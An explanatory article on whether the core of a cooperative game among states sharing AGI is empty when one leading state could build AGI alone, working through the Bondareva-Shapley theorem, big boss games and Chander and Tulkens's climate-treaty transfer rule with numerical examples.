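# Whether the core of an AGI-sharing game is empty when one state could build AGI alone

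## What is the core of a cooperative game, and who plays in an AGI-sharing game?

The core of a cooperative game is the set of all divisions of a group's joint gains under which no member or smaller group of members could do better by leaving. Some games have many such divisions. If a game has none, its core is empty, and under any split some members could gain by leaving, alone or together. Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies what groups can gain by acting together and how they might share it.

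An AGI-sharing game applies the idea to states and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of work that people do. Several states could build AGI in a joint project that they all run and share, and then divide the gains. One of them, the leader, is ahead in AI and could build AGI without the others, the followers. The leader's solo option is what it expects to get by building AGI outside the joint project. If the solo option is nearly as good as the joint project, there may be no division of the gains that satisfies every state and every group of states.

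### AGI and the reasons for sharing it

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for this with the kind of cognitive tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition and several others, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general. Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. OpenAI has said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on 3 September 2026. By some older definitions AGI arrived years earlier, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

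An economic definition of AGI best suits a question about dividing gains. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, and do them more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Forethought's companion piece, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, requires only that the AI perform as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. The cost condition is worth keeping because cheap work is a large part of what the states would be dividing.

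A leader might share AGI because partners could pay part of the cost of building it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. Forethought projects that the largest training run (the computation that produces a model) will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold. Partners also control things the leader needs. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory to the American technology industry, which in turn supplies them with processors, models and cloud services. The leader also needs researchers, some of whom might not want to help build AGI if a single foreign state would end up wholly dominant.

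Safety gives both sides a reason to cooperate. A project with no close competitor could slow down or pause at a dangerous stage without a rival overtaking it, and partners would probably insist on checks that stop any one government from taking sole control. But Forethought, which favours an international project and has drafted a treaty for one, concedes that it would be more bureaucratic than a purely American project and that more participants could make its secrets harder to protect.

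The followers' main motive is fear of exclusion, and they had reason for it in 2026. Anthropic announced that it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public model. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Some people in the affected countries now want to pool resources and build frontier models together.

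### Players, worth and the core

The players are states. L is the leader, A and B are two followers, and N is the set of all three. A coalition is any group of states that could act together, including a single state or the full set N.

Each coalition S has a worth, written v(S), which is the total payoff it can secure for its members. v(L) is the value of the leader's solo option, v(AB) is what the two followers could achieve as a pair, and v(N) is the worth of the joint project. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, describe worth as a quantity of "some commodity-money". This assumes that members of a coalition can make side payments, which are transfers of money or other benefits between members as part of the deal. For example, a follower that supplies chips but gains little from AGI directly can be paid in cash. Only the coalition's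 total matters, because the members can split it in any way they like.

Assigning a single number to each coalition also assumes that its payoff does not depend on what outsiders do, as Manea's lecture notes *Cooperative Games* (2017) state explicitly. A rival AGI programme would violate this assumption. Economists who study climate treaties face a similar problem, so they use a variant called the gamma-core, which specifies how outsiders behave.

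A game is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose by merging. In symbols, for any coalitions S and T with no member in common,

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The usual defence of this assumption is that a merged coalition could always let its two halves carry on as before, so it should do at least as well as they did apart. This defence is good but not conclusive for AGI, because if merging two programmes brings in both governments' spies and bureaucrats, the merged programme may be worth less than the two separate ones.

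Now let x be a proposed division of the joint project's worth, which gives x(L) to the leader, x(A) to A and x(B) to B. A coalition blocks the division if its members could get more by leaving than the division gives them in total. The core consists of the divisions that no coalition blocks. Formally, x is in the core if

x(L) + x(A) + x(B) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

where x(S) is the sum of the shares of the states in S. The equation requires the states to hand out the whole worth and no more. The inequalities give every coalition at least its own worth. Donald Gillies introduced the notion in his Princeton thesis of 1953.

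Suppose there are only two states, L and A. L, the leader, could secure 80 alone, A could secure 5 alone, and together they could secure 100. Any division that gives L between 80 and 95, and A the rest, is in the core. If L could secure 94 alone, the range would narrow to between 94 and 95, but the core would still not be empty. It is empty only if the amounts they could secure alone add up to more than 100, and in that case the states have no reason to work together anyway. For two players, then, the core is non-empty exactly when the game is superadditive. Being in the core does not depend on fairness, so splits of 80 to 20 and 95 to 5 are both in the core of the first example.

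### Three states and the Bondareva-Shapley theorem

A third state brings in something new, namely pairs. Each state now has two possible partners outside the joint project, and a division has to satisfy all three pairs at once as well as each state singly. The core of a three-state game is non-empty if and only if all five of these conditions hold:

- v(L) + v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(N)
- v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N)
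- v(A) + v(LB) ≤ v(N)
- v(B) + v(LA) ≤ v(N)
- v(LA) + v(LB) + v(AB) ≤ 2v(N)

A core division requires these conditions because no group will accept less than it can get on its own. The leader must receive at least v(L), and A and B together must receive at least v(AB). All three shares come out of v(N), so v(L) + v(AB) cannot exceed v(N). The same reasoning applies whenever the states split into separate groups. For the three pairs, L and A together must receive at least v(LA), L and B at least v(LB), and A and B at least v(AB). Adding these requirements counts each state's share twice, because each state belongs to two pairs. The shares counted this way total 2v(N), so v(LA) + v(LB) + v(AB) cannot exceed 2v(N).

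The five conditions are also enough, though this is less obvious. It follows from a theorem that Olga Bondareva proved in 1963 and Shapley proved independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). The theorem uses balanced collections of coalitions. A collection is balanced if each coalition in it can be given a positive weight so that, for every state, the weights of the coalitions containing that state add up to 1. Any partition of the states into separate groups is balanced, with a weight of 1 on each group. The three pairs LA, LB and AB are balanced with a weight of one half each, since every state is in two of them. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025) accordingly treat balanced collections as a generalisation of partitions in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability*.

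Manea reads the weights as shares of time. Each state has one unit of time and divides it among the coalitions it belongs to, and a coalition that is active for half the time produces half its worth. A game is balanced if no such timetable yields more in total than the joint project running full time:

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every balanced collection, where λ(S) is the weight on coalition S.

The Bondareva-Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced. The proof uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Suppose a sponsor wants the smallest total bill that pays the states enough that no coalition would leave. The core is non-empty exactly when that bill is no larger than v(N), because the joint project can then cover it. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest bill equals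 the largest total that any balanced timetable can produce. The joint project can therefore pay every state enough to stay if no balanced timetable produces more than v(N).

For three states, this test requires only the five conditions. Four come from the partitions of L, A and B into two or three groups. The fifth, on the pairs, comes from giving each pair a weight of one half (multiplying through by two gives the form above). Larger games need many more checks, and no list of the necessary collections went beyond four players until Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generated them for up to seven. The list depends only on the number of players, so analysts can reuse it for any payoffs.

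If the game is superadditive, the four partition conditions hold automatically and only the condition on pairs needs checking. This shortcut is safe only if one has checked superadditivity. Dehez and Pacini give an example in which three players are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs are worth 40, 69 and 66. A joint worth of 87.5 would satisfy the condition on pairs. But the player worth 25 and the pair of the other two, worth 66, can get 91 without a three-way agreement, so the core is empty unless the joint worth is at least 91. The core can be nonempty even when some mergers lose value. In another of their examples, the players are worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, the pairs 2, 5 and 8, and all three together 10. The two weakest players get 2 as a pair and 3 separately, yet the division 2, 3, 5 is in the core.

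The core can be empty because of what pairs can achieve on their own, even when cooperation among all three states is clearly worthwhile. Suppose three equally strong states, A, B and C, are each worth 0 alone, any two together are worth 80, and all three together are worth 100. The game is superadditive, and bringing the third state into any pair adds 20. But the three pairs' worths add up to 240, more than twice 100, so the core is empty.

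No agreement in this game is stable. Suppose the three states first agree to an equal split of 33⅓ each. A and B can do better by leaving together and taking 40 each, which gives C nothing. C can then offer A 45 and keep 35, so both gain and B gets nothing. B can respond by offering C 40 and keeping 40, which leaves A with nothing. Returning to the joint project doesn't end the cycle, because however the states divide 100, some pair gets at most 66⅔ in total and could get 80 by leaving. The core would be non-empty if each pair's worth fell to 66⅔ or less, and at exactly 66⅔ it would contain only the equal split. No state in this example can get anything alone, so all of the instability comes from the pairs.

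### One player per state, one scale for the gains

The model treats each state as one player, although companies own the leading AI models. The June 2026 episode suggests that a government can at least control what its companies share abroad. That doesn't mean it can commit them to a joint project, and Forethought envisages that the project would contract out development to firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A firm that could refuse would be a separate player, and a division would have to satisfy it too. Treating state and firm as one player removes this condition, so a division that a company would upset can appear stable in the model. Any division that would be stable with firms as separate players is still stable in the model.

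The other simplification is that all gains are measured on one scale. Ray's lecture notes on cooperative game theory treat this as a special case. In general, a coalition has a set of possible payoff combinations, and a single number can describe them only if gains are freely transferable. Income from AGI is fairly easy to transfer, but security and political control are harder. Forethought warns that states left out of an American project could face "total disempowerment", and a government that took this warning seriously might not give up a say in how the project runs for any sum of money. If money cannot compensate a state, a division may fail even though it satisfies the five inequalities.

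## Does a strong solo option empty the core by itself?

A strong solo option usually shrinks the core without emptying it, because the leader will give up little in a joint project. In the extreme case where v(L) and v(N) are both 100 and the followers can secure nothing without the leader, the division 100, 0, 0 is in the core. The followers gain nothing by joining, but they have no better alternative, and the leader cannot get more than 100 with or without partners. In a superadditive game, the core can be empty only if the followers can secure something without the leader. How much they must be able to secure depends partly on how strong the leader is.

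### The cooperation-surplus test

Since the leader must get at least v(L), the followers can receive at most v(N) − v(L) between them, which is the cooperation surplus. Of the five conditions for a non-empty core with three states, only two contain v(L). Moving v(L) to the other side turns them into limits on what the followers could get without the leader:

- v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(N) − v(L)
- v(AB) ≤ v(N) − v(L)

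So a high v(L) empties the core only if the followers, acting singly or as a pair, could secure more than the surplus.

There is one complication. In a superadditive game, the leader and A together are worth at least v(L) + v(A), so a stronger leader also means stronger pairs, and strong pairs can empty a core. With three states, though, this indirect effect is never enough. Suppose v(LA) and v(LB) are as low as superadditivity allows, at v(L) + v(A) and v(L) + v(B). The condition on the three pairs then becomes

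2v(L) + v(A) + v(B) + v(AB) ≤ 2v(N),

which is the sum of the two conditions above. Any game that passes both of them passes this one too. For the pairs to cause trouble, the leader must gain something extra from working with a single follower.

The stronger the leader's solo option, the less the followers' alternative must be worth to empty the core. If v(N) is 100 and v(L) is 80, the surplus test fails when the followers' alternative is worth more than 20. If v(L) is 99, the alternative only has to be worth more than 1. A rival programme worth very little compared with the leader's could therefore make every division unstable.

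### A base case with a small core

Suppose a joint project between the leader L and two followers, A and B, is worth v(N) = 100. The leader's solo option is worth v(L) = 90, while each follower alone can secure nothing, so v(A) = v(B) = 0. The leader and either follower are together worth v(LA) = v(LB) = 94, and the two followers together are worth v(AB) = 5.

In this game, the first follower to join the leader adds 4 and the second adds 6. The followers' contributions complement each other, as they might if one supplied lithography machines and the other high-bandwidth memory. The game is superadditive, and the pairs' worths add up to 193, below the limit of 200.

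The split 92, 4, 4 is stable. The leader gets more than the 90 it could secure alone, the leader and either follower together get 96 where they could secure 94, and the followers get 8 where they could secure 5. Other stable splits give the leader anything from 90 to 95. Below 90, the leader would do better alone, and above 95, A and B would leave together because they would have less than 5 between them.

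Each follower also has a ceiling of its own. If A received more than 6, the leader and B would have less than 94 and would do better without A. This ceiling is A's marginal contribution, the amount by which the joint project's worth would fall if A dropped out:

M(A) = v(N) − v(LB) = 100 − 94 = 6.

B can also receive at most 6. When the leader gets only 90, the followers share 10, and each must receive between 4 and 6. When the leader gets 95, the followers can split the remaining 5 in any way, so even 95, 5, 0 is in the core.

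If v(L) rises to 94 and everything else stays the same, the core is still nonempty, but the range of payoffs it allows the leader narrows to between 94 and 95. If v(L) rises to 95, and v(LA) and v(LB) also rise to 95 to keep the game superadditive, the leader gets exactly 95 and the followers share 5. If v(L) rises above 95, the core is empty. The limit is 95 only because the followers could secure 5 as a pair. If they could secure nothing, the core would be nonempty for any v(L) up to 100.

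Each of the two games below changes one feature of the base case and leaves v(L) at 90. Both have an empty core, but for different reasons.

| Game | v(AB) | v(LA) and v(LB) | Marginal contribution of each follower | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5 | 94 | 6 | Leader gets 90 to 95 |
| Stronger rival bloc | 12 | 94 | 6 | Empty |
| Dispensable followers | 5 | 98 | 2 | Empty |

### A rival bloc worth more than the surplus

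Suppose A and B could secure 12 as a pair. They would accept no less than 12 between them, and the leader would accept no less than 90, but the joint project yields only 100, so the game fails the surplus test by 2. This is the only condition that fails, since the pairs' worths add up to 94 + 94 + 12 = 200, which is just within the limit. If v(AB) were 10, the core would not be empty, and it would give the leader 90 and each follower between 4 and 6.

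In this game the leader and the rival bloc earn a total of 102 when they work separately, which is 2 more than the joint project would earn. On these numbers, the states have no reason to form the project, and it would be odd to call its collapse a failure of bargaining.

This game is not superadditive, so merging must reduce total value in some way. Bureaucracy and leaks could do this, and so could loss of control. The 12 might include the value that A and B place on commanding their own AGI, which they would lose in a project dominated by the leader.

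The figure of 12 is also a demanding assumption. *On the set of balanced games* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda, 2025) defines a coalition's worth as the most it can guarantee whatever the outsiders do, so A and B must be able to secure 12 even with a hostile leader racing against them. If each programme would damage the other, assessing them separately overstates the worth of both the pair and the leader.

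### Two followers, either of which the leader could drop

If v(AB) is 5 again but the leader can secure 98 with either follower, the game is superadditive. The joint project is worth more than any way of splitting up: the leader alone and the followers as a pair would earn 95 in total, and the leader and one follower as a pair, with the other follower alone, would earn 98. The surplus is still 10, twice what the followers could secure as a pair, but the core is empty because the three pairs' worths add up to 201, more than twice the joint project's worth of 100.

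The followers now partly duplicate each other. The first to join the leader adds 8 and the second only 2, as might happen if both mainly offered money or electricity. The leader and B will therefore drop A if A gets more than 2, and the leader and A will drop B if B gets more than 2. That leaves at most 4 for the two followers. But together they add 10 to what the leader could get alone, and they could get 5 without the leader. The core is empty because no division can give them at least 5 in total and no more than 2 each.

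Suppose the leader starts with 92 and A and B with 4 each. The leader and A can leave B out and split 98, with 93 for the leader and 5 for A. B can then offer to take A's place for 3, which gives the leader 95, and A can win it back by accepting 1, which gives the leader 97. A and B now have 1 between them but could get 5 as a pair, so they leave together. The leader, now alone with 90, can offer A 4 and keep 94. This leaves B with nothing again, and the bidding restarts.

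Weakening the leader's solo option would not make the core nonempty. Even if v(L) were 0, the pairs' worths would still add up to 201 and the core would still be empty. The leader upsets every division by threatening to leave with one follower, which does not depend on the solo option. The core is only narrowly empty, however. If v(LA) and v(LB) were 97.5, it would contain the single division 95, 2.5, 2.5, and at 98 an outside subsidy of half a unit would make it nonempty.

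An estimate of how well the leader could do alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an AGI project has a stable division. The answer also depends on how well the leader could do with a few chosen partners, which may be a more realistic alternative to a broad joint project than working alone.

### A fourth state

Kroupa and Studený (2018), in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*, list the forty-one conditions that apply once a fourth state, C, joins the game. One of the four-player conditions involves the solo option in a way that has no counterpart with three states. It comes from the coalitions L, LAB, AC and BC, each with a weight of one half. Every state belongs to exactly two of these coalitions, so the collection is balanced, and the core can be non-empty only if

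v(L) + v(LAB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N).

Suppose A or B would need a component made by C for any programme outside the leader's. The coalitions AC, BC and ABC are then worth 7 each, while A and B together can secure nothing without C. No state except the leader can secure anything alone. The leader is worth 90 alone or with any one follower, 98 with A and B, and 97 with C and either A or B. The joint project of all four is again worth 100. The game is superadditive, and the joint project's surplus of 10 over what the leader could secure alone exceeds the 7 that the followers could secure as a bloc.

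The core is nevertheless empty, because 90 + 98 + 7 + 7 = 202, which is more than twice the total of 100. The leader, A and B could secure 98 without C, so C can receive at most 2. A and C could secure 7 together, so A must receive at least 5, and the same is true of B. The three followers therefore need at least 12 between them, but the leader can secure 90 alone, which leaves only 10. Giving C less than 2 would increase the shortfall, since A and B would each need correspondingly more. If v(L) were 88, and v(LAC) and v(LBC) were 95, there would be exactly one stable division, with 88 for the leader, 5 each for A and B, and 2 for C.

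Comparing the surplus with the followers' bloc would not have revealed this. With two followers, that comparison and the one for single followers cover every effect a strong solo option can have. With three, the followers can also form overlapping pairs, and a strong leader leaves less to satisfy all those pairs at once.

Superadditivity gives another way to reach the same result. L and AC have no member in common, so in a superadditive game LAC is worth at least v(L) + v(AC). Kroupa and Studený's list also includes the test on LAC, LAB and BC, and any superadditive game that passes it must also pass the test on L, LAB, AC and BC. Similar steps make most of the forty-one conditions redundant for superadditive games. Eleven remain, and none of them contains the worth of a single state. A strong solo option therefore affects the core indirectly, by setting a minimum for what the leader could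 achieve with some of the followers.

Checking the conditions one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of players grows. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that, for a large number of players n, there are approximately 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! collections to check. For a project with ten members, it is much easier to solve the linear programme for the sponsor's smallest bill, which has about a thousand constraints, one per coalition.

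### When nothing is possible without the leader

A state that can build AGI alone is not necessarily indispensable, because others may be able to build it too. Game theorists have a well-developed account of games in which one player really is indispensable. Muto, Nakayama, Potters and Tijs analysed them in *On big boss games* (1988), where the "big boss" is the indispensable player and the others are weak players. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players in Big Boss games*, give three conditions, and Zinchenko, in *On Polytope of (0-1)-normal Big Boss Games*, supplies names for them:

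- Monotonicity: a coalition never loses worth by gaining members.
- The boss property: every coalition without the boss is worth 0.
- The union property: for any coalition S that contains the boss, v(N) − v(S) is at least the sum of the marginal contributions of the players outside S.

The union property means that weak players as a group add at least the sum of their individual marginal contributions. It holds when they can partly substitute for one another, like the dispensable followers above, who together add 10 but have marginal contributions of only 2 each.

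The first two conditions alone guarantee that a big boss game has a nonempty core. If the boss receives all of v(N), no coalition can gain by leaving. A coalition without the boss is worth 0, which its members already receive. A coalition with the boss already receives v(N), and by monotonicity it could not secure more on its own.

*Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) applies the same reasoning to simple games, in which every coalition either wins or loses. A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has at least one veto player, meaning a player that belongs to every winning coalition. If AGI were a single prize that each coalition either won or lost, a leader able to win alone would have a veto only if no group of followers could win without it.

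No weak player can receive more than its marginal contribution, because the other players would do better without it. A coalition S that includes the boss receives v(N) minus the shares of the players outside S. Each of those shares is at most that player's marginal contribution, so by the union property S receives at least v(S) and has no reason to leave. The core therefore consists of every division that gives each weak player between zero and its marginal contribution and gives the boss the rest.

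Alparslan-Gök's *Lecture Notes on Cooperative Game Theory* gives an example in which a boss and two weak players can earn 100 together, while the boss can earn 70 with the first weak player alone or 60 with the second. The weak players' marginal contributions are therefore 40 and 30, so the boss receives between 30 and 100 in the core. The τ-value, a standard compromise, gives each weak player half its marginal contribution, so they receive 20 and 15 and the boss receives 65. The boss can secure nothing alone, but the core still includes the division that gives it all 100 because the weak players can earn nothing without it.

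Information market games are a special case that resembles AGI. *Information market games* (Muto, Potters and Tijs, 1989) studies firms competing to sell a new product when only one of them has the technology and perfect patent protection. *Big boss games, clan games and information market games* (Tijs, 1990) treats these games alongside big boss games, with the firm that starts with the information as the boss.

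Suppose a patent holder can sell 90 worth of the product by itself. Firm A could reach another market worth 2, firm B could reach a different one worth 2, and either firm could reach a third worth 6. The patent holder and one firm are together worth 98, and all three are worth 100. These are the numbers of the dispensable-followers game, except that A and B are worth nothing as a pair, because neither may make the product without the patent holder. The core is nonempty and gives A and B between 0 and 2 each. The patent holder gets at least 96, well above its solo worth of 90, because A and B compete for the market that either could serve. So in a big boss game, the solo option need not even determine the leader's minimum share.

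The boss property fails once followers can build something themselves. In *Information market games*, a patent guarantees the property by law. The equivalent for AGI would be that followers could neither train nor steal a comparable model, which is a strong assumption when several countries are pursuing the technology.

Without the boss property, the core can be empty, but it need not be. If there are two followers, neither can secure anything alone, and the other two conditions still hold, the core is nonempty as long as v(AB) is no greater than M(A) + M(B). In the example just given, that limit is 4, so the core is empty when v(AB) is 5. The base case has a nonempty core even though it lacks both the boss property and the union property, which fails because the followers add 10 together while their marginal contributions sum to 12.

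The limit can be as low as zero. In the glove game, another of Alparslan-Gök's examples, two players each own a left glove and a third owns a right glove. A matching pair is worth 10, and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. Only one left glove is needed, so the only core division gives all 10 to the owner of the right glove. If the two left gloves were worth even 1 as a pair, the core would be empty. When followers are perfect substitutes for each other, the core is empty if they can earn even a small amount together without the leader.

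If the leader, L, could not build AGI without machines that only A makes, L would have no solo option and A would be indispensable too. L and A would then form a clan, a group whose members must all be present for a coalition to have any value. Zinchenko notes that results for clan games carry over to big boss games. A core exists here for much the same reason, since L and A can divide everything between themselves and no coalition could do better by breaking away.

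A case from Rotterdam harbour shows how a big boss can lose its position. Alparslan-Gök's notes on lectures by Stef Tijs describe three firms that wanted to plan their container trucking together so that fewer trucks would run empty. One firm had developed an excellent routing program, and the firms quarrelled over how much the other two should pay towards its cost. Tijs's group, which was advising the firms, modelled the problem as a sequence of games. The firm with the program was a big boss in the early periods, but the other two were worth more as a pair in later ones, because the group expected them to have a good program of their own after two or three years. The firms accepted a division on this basis within a month. After two years, the first firm split from the other two, which stayed together. The notes do not give a reason for the split, but it came around the time the group had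 expected the two firms to manage without the first.

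## What did Chander and Tulkens prove, and how do their transfers work?

Countries that leave a climate treaty still suffer from everyone else's emissions, so what they can secure depends on what the others do next. Economists call this kind of effect an externality. It means that a coalition has no single worth, and the same is true when there is a rival AGI programme.

In *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) specified how outsiders respond when a coalition leaves, which again gave each coalition a definite worth. They proved that the resulting game has a non-empty core by giving a formula for side payments that leads to a division in the core.

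### Emissions with and without a treaty

In their model, a country's income rises with its own emissions, because production pollutes, but each extra tonne adds less income than the one before. The country also suffers damage that rises with the total emissions of all countries. Its payoff is

C_i(E_i) − D_i(E),

where E_i is country i's own emissions, E is the total, C_i is its income and D_i is the damage it suffers. A tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Greenhouse gases fit this description. Acid rain does not, as Flåm (2002), in *Balanced Environmental Games*, points out, because it falls more heavily on some regions than on others.

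Without a treaty, each country ignores the harm its emissions do abroad. It cuts them until cutting another tonne would cost it more than the harm that tonne does at home. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can gain by changing its emissions while the others keep theirs the same.

A treaty that maximises the countries' combined payoff requires deeper cuts. Every country cuts emissions until the cost of cutting the next tonne equals the harm that tonne does to all countries together. The cost of the last tonne cut is then the same everywhere, so the countries that can cut cheaply cut the most. But a country that can cut cheaply and suffers little damage from emissions may end up worse off than with no treaty, in which case it will not sign unless the others pay it.

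### The gamma worth of a coalition

Chander and Tulkens assume that when a coalition leaves the treaty, its members choose their emissions together to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider acts alone to maximise its own. In equilibrium, the coalition and each outsider respond optimally to one another. The coalition's total payoff in that equilibrium is its gamma worth, and the gamma-core is the core of the game with these worths. If a single country leaves, every country acts alone, so its gamma worth is its no-agreement payoff. The gamma worth of all the countries together is their combined payoff at the joint optimum.

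The splitting assumption, that all the remaining states act alone once a coalition leaves, makes leaving unattractive. A country that leaves the treaty cannot enjoy cleaner air from the others' continued cooperation, because that cooperation ends. Chander's *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (2003) defends the assumption with a theory of how coalitions form, but other assumptions about outsiders can change the answer.

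### Three countries and a cheap abater

In this example, three countries, L, A and B, each choose their abatement, the amount by which they cut their emissions. Each unit of abatement, whoever does it, is worth 1 to L, 2 to A and 3 to B. Abating an amount a costs a²/8 for L and a²/2 for each of A and B. L can therefore abate most cheaply but gains least from each unit.

After *a* units of abatement, the next unit costs L *a*/4, and it costs A or B *a*. Acting alone, each country abates until the next unit costs as much as that country gains from it. L gains 1 per unit, so it stops at 4 units. A gains 2 and stops at 2, and B gains 3 and stops at 3. Total abatement is 9 units, and L's payoff is 9 − 4²/8 = 7. At the joint optimum, each country abates until the next unit costs 6, the sum of the three benefits, so L abates 24 units and A and B abate 6 each.

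| | L | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abatement with no agreement | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Payoff with no agreement | 7 | 16 | 22.5 | 45.5 |
| Abatement at the joint optimum | 24 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Payoff before transfers | −36 | 54 | 90 | 108 |
| Transfer | +53.42 | −17.17 | −36.25 | 0 |
| Payoff after transfers | 17.42 | 36.83 | 53.75 | 108 |

The treaty raises the combined payoff from 45.5 to 108. But L does two thirds of the work, and without transfers it would get −36, when it could get 7 by refusing the treaty.

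### The transfer rule

Under Chander and Tulkens's rule, each country keeps the income it would have had with no agreement, and then bears a share of the total cost of the extra abatement in proportion to its marginal damage, the harm that one more unit of pollution does to it. Written as a formula, the transfer to country i is

T_i = −(y_i* − ȳ_i) + (d_i / d_N)(y_N* − ȳ_N),

where y_i* is its income at the joint optimum after paying for its own abatement, ȳ_i is the same thing with no agreement, and d_i is its marginal damage. The subscript N marks the sum over all countries. The left-hand term refunds whatever the treaty costs the country, and the right-hand term charges it a share of the whole bill.

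In the example, the treaty raises total abatement costs from 8.5 to 108, an increase of 99.5. L's own costs rise by 70, which the rule refunds. L then pays a sixth of the total increase, or 16.58, because it receives 1 of the 6 units of benefit from each unit of abatement. L therefore receives a net transfer of 53.42. A pays a third of the total increase and B pays half.

In *Climate coalitions*, Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens (2007) write the rule as a division of the gain from cooperation, in which each country gets its no-agreement payoff plus a share of the gain proportional to its marginal damage. The gain here is 62.5, so L gets 7 plus a sixth of 62.5, which is the same 17.42. The two versions agree when damage is linear, meaning every unit of pollution does the same harm, but can differ when it is not.

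The payments could also be made through technology transfer or tradable emission certificates, which Kersting, Duscha and Weitzel (2017) mention as alternatives to cash in *Cooperation on Climate Change under Economic Linkages*. With certificates, the treaty could oblige L to abate about 15.1 units, A 8.9 and B 12.0, and let them trade. At a price of 6 per unit, L would abate 24 units and sell the excess to A and B for the same 53.42. Flåm shows that such trade can produce a core division quite generally, once the countries have fixed total emissions by contract and allocated the emission rights.

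### Checking the coalitions

The rule leaves every country better off than with no agreement, but pairs could still object. If L and A leave together, they jointly value each unit of abatement at 3, so L abates 12 units and A abates 3. B, acting alone, also abates 3. Total abatement is 18, and the pair's gamma worth is 3 × 18 − 12²/8 − 3²/2 = 31.5. The same calculation gives the worths of the other pairs.

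| Coalition | Gamma worth | Payoff before transfers | Payoff after transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7 | −36 | 17.42 |
| A | 16 | 54 | 36.83 |
| B | 22.5 | 90 | 53.75 |
| LA | 31.5 | 18 | 54.25 |
| LB | 48 | 54 | 71.17 |
| AB | 45 | 144 | 90.58 |

Before transfers, L would leave alone, and L and A would leave together. After transfers, no coalition would leave or come close to leaving. The core contains many other divisions, in which L's payoff ranges from 7, its solo worth, to 63, which is 108 minus the 45 that A and B could secure as a pair. Chander and Tulkens's rule gives L a payoff in the lower part of that range.

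The core in this example does not depend on L's solo option being weak, though it is worth only 7 out of a joint 108. Suppose L also received 1,000 whatever happened. Its solo worth would be 1,007 out of a joint worth of 1,108, or about 91 percent. Every coalition that includes L would be worth 1,000 more, so adding 1,000 to L's share of any division would leave A and B with exactly the bargaining range they had before.

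### Why no coalition gains by leaving

When damage is linear, a short argument shows why the rule works for any number of countries and any convex costs (costs that rise faster the more a country abates). In that case, an outsider's best abatement does not depend on what others do. For example, B abates 3 units whenever it acts alone.

Suppose the treaty adopted the plan that coalition S would choose if it left, with the outsiders at their no-agreement levels. Total abatement would be the same, so S's members would get the same benefits. But under the transfer rule they would bear only part of the extra cost, instead of all of it as they would on their own. They would therefore do at least as well inside the treaty as outside.

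Moving the treaty from that plan to the joint optimum raises the combined payoff. Each country i receives a fixed fraction, d_i/d_N, of any added benefit and bears the same fraction of any added cost, so it also receives that fraction of any net gain. S therefore gains again, and its final payoff is at least its gamma worth.

If L and A acted alone, their plan would involve extra costs of 18.5. Under the treaty they would pay half of that, because they receive half the benefits, so their payoff would rise from 31.5 to 40.75. Moving to the joint optimum then raises the three countries' combined payoff from 81 to 108. L and A receive half of that gain, which brings their payoff to 54.25.

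The argument also explains why the rule uses marginal damage rather than a measure such as population or wealth. When countries share the costs of abatement in proportion to its benefits to them, they all want the same amount, which is the joint optimum. Flåm traces this feature to the ratio equilibrium, an older idea in public economics in which each participant pays a fixed share of the cost of a public good and all then ask for the same quantity.

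### Beyond linear damage

Climate damage is probably not linear, since a fourth degree of warming should do more harm than the first. Curved damage creates two problems for the argument above. Outsiders respond to a coalition's cuts by polluting more, and the ratios between countries' marginal damages may differ between the joint optimum and the coalition's plan. Chander and Tulkens also proved their result for a second case, which allows curved damage but requires all countries to have identical production functions, so that equal emissions produce equal incomes. This requirement excludes a country like L, whose costs differ from everyone else's, so it would be a poor fit for a game with a technological leader.

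Helm (2001), in *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game*, removed both restrictions by showing that the gamma-core is non-empty under standard convexity assumptions alone. Income must rise with a country's own emissions at a diminishing rate, and damage must rise with total emissions at a constant or increasing rate. Within these limits, income and damage can differ across countries in any way.

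Helm shows that the game is balanced and then applies the Bondareva-Shapley theorem, and Flåm's proof takes the same approach. The balancing weights can be read as the share of time a country spends in each of its coalitions, and the country emits a different amount in each one. If a treaty instead has every country emit its own average all the time, each country earns at least as much, because income has diminishing returns to emissions.

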